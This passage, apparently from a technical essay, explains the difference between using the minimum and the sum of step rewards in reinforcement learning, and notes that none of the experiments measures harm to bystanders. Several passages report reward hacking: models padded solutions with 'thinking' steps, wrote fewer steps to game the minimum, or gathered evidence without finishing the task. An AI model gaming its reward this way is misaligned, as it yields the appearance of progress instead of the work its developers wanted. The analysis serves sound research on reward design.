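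For a harm penalty, the equivalent would be to train several models to predict the harm to a single bystander and use the highest prediction. That would guard against underestimating that harm, but it wouldn't stop the agent from favouring one bystander over another.

### The weakest step of a solution

Some reward models score every step of a solution instead of only the final answer. The usual return adds up the scores of the remaining steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) replaces the sum with the minimum:

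$$G_t = \min(r_t, r_{t+1}, \dots, r_n).$$

To use this with ordinary reinforcement learning, the method first transforms the step scores so that adding up the transformed scores gives the minimum.

Suppose a solution has three steps with scores of 0.9, −0.6 and 0.8. The sum is 1.1, which looks good despite the faulty second step, while the minimum is −0.6. Adding ten harmless steps that score 0.5 each would raise the sum to 6.1 but leave the minimum at −0.6. The return is easier to estimate when it is the minimum, because the minimum stays within the range of a single step's score, while a sum can grow with the solution's length.

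In *Stop Summation*'s experiments, training on the sum made "thinking" steps more likely until the model wrote only those and never solved the problem. In the example the paper analyses, training on the minimum made every step of a faulty solution less likely and reduced the probability of the first wrong step the most.

A model can also exploit the minimum by writing fewer steps, because another step can lower it but never raise it. The model therefore still needs a reward for reaching the right answer.

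*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports that models trained to edit videos failed in a way similar to the failure with sums. With a fixed weight on step rewards, those rewards kept rising after update 30 while the reward for the finished edit fell. The models kept gathering evidence but often stopped before committing to a result. The experimenters corrected this by reducing the weight on step rewards to zero between updates 20 and 30, without using a minimum. On one type of task, the score then improved by 0.141 over the untrained model, compared with 0.050 for training on the final result alone.

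### Why a minimum inside the reward is easier to train on

Let $r_j(y)$ be the score that judge $j$ gives to answer $y$, where a judge can be a reward model or a group of people. The two places for the minimum give

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\min_j r_j(y)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_j \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_j(y)\big].$$

These correspond to the average worst harm and the worst average harm. The average worst harm works like an ordinary reward as long as the judges don't change, so a single answer gives an unbiased gradient estimate. The worst average harm depends on which judge's average is worst under the current policy. That is why the strict worst-task weights jumped in the experiments by Ramesh and colleagues, while a minimum over reward models needs no such weights.

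Language models also avoid the memory problem that usually comes with a minimum inside the reward. The state is the whole text so far, so if the scores depend only on the text, the state is enough to compute the lowest score so far.

Putting the minimum inside the reward makes training easier because it changes the objective. If one group likes short answers and another likes long ones, this reward favours medium-length answers, even if both groups would be happier on average with a mixture of short and long. Training can also stall, as with irreducible harm, if one judge gives every attempt the same lowest score.

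### No bystanders yet

None of these experiments measures harm to a bystander. Suppose a user asks a language model for an online review accusing a plumber of fraud. The user may like the result, every reward model may score it highly, and each step of the writing may be sound, but none of these objectives accounts for any harm to the plumber.

The groups in these experiments also differ from bystanders. Some are groups of maths problems, which compete only for the model's parameters and training time, since failing one problem does no harm to another. Others are groups of users, and pleasing them is the task. The experiments therefore don't test whether a model would give up task reward to protect somebody outside the conversation, or what happens if that person can't be helped.

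The harm would also be harder to measure. A developer can check a maths answer or score a review with a reward model within seconds, but the plumber's losses depend on who reads the review and what they do in the following weeks.
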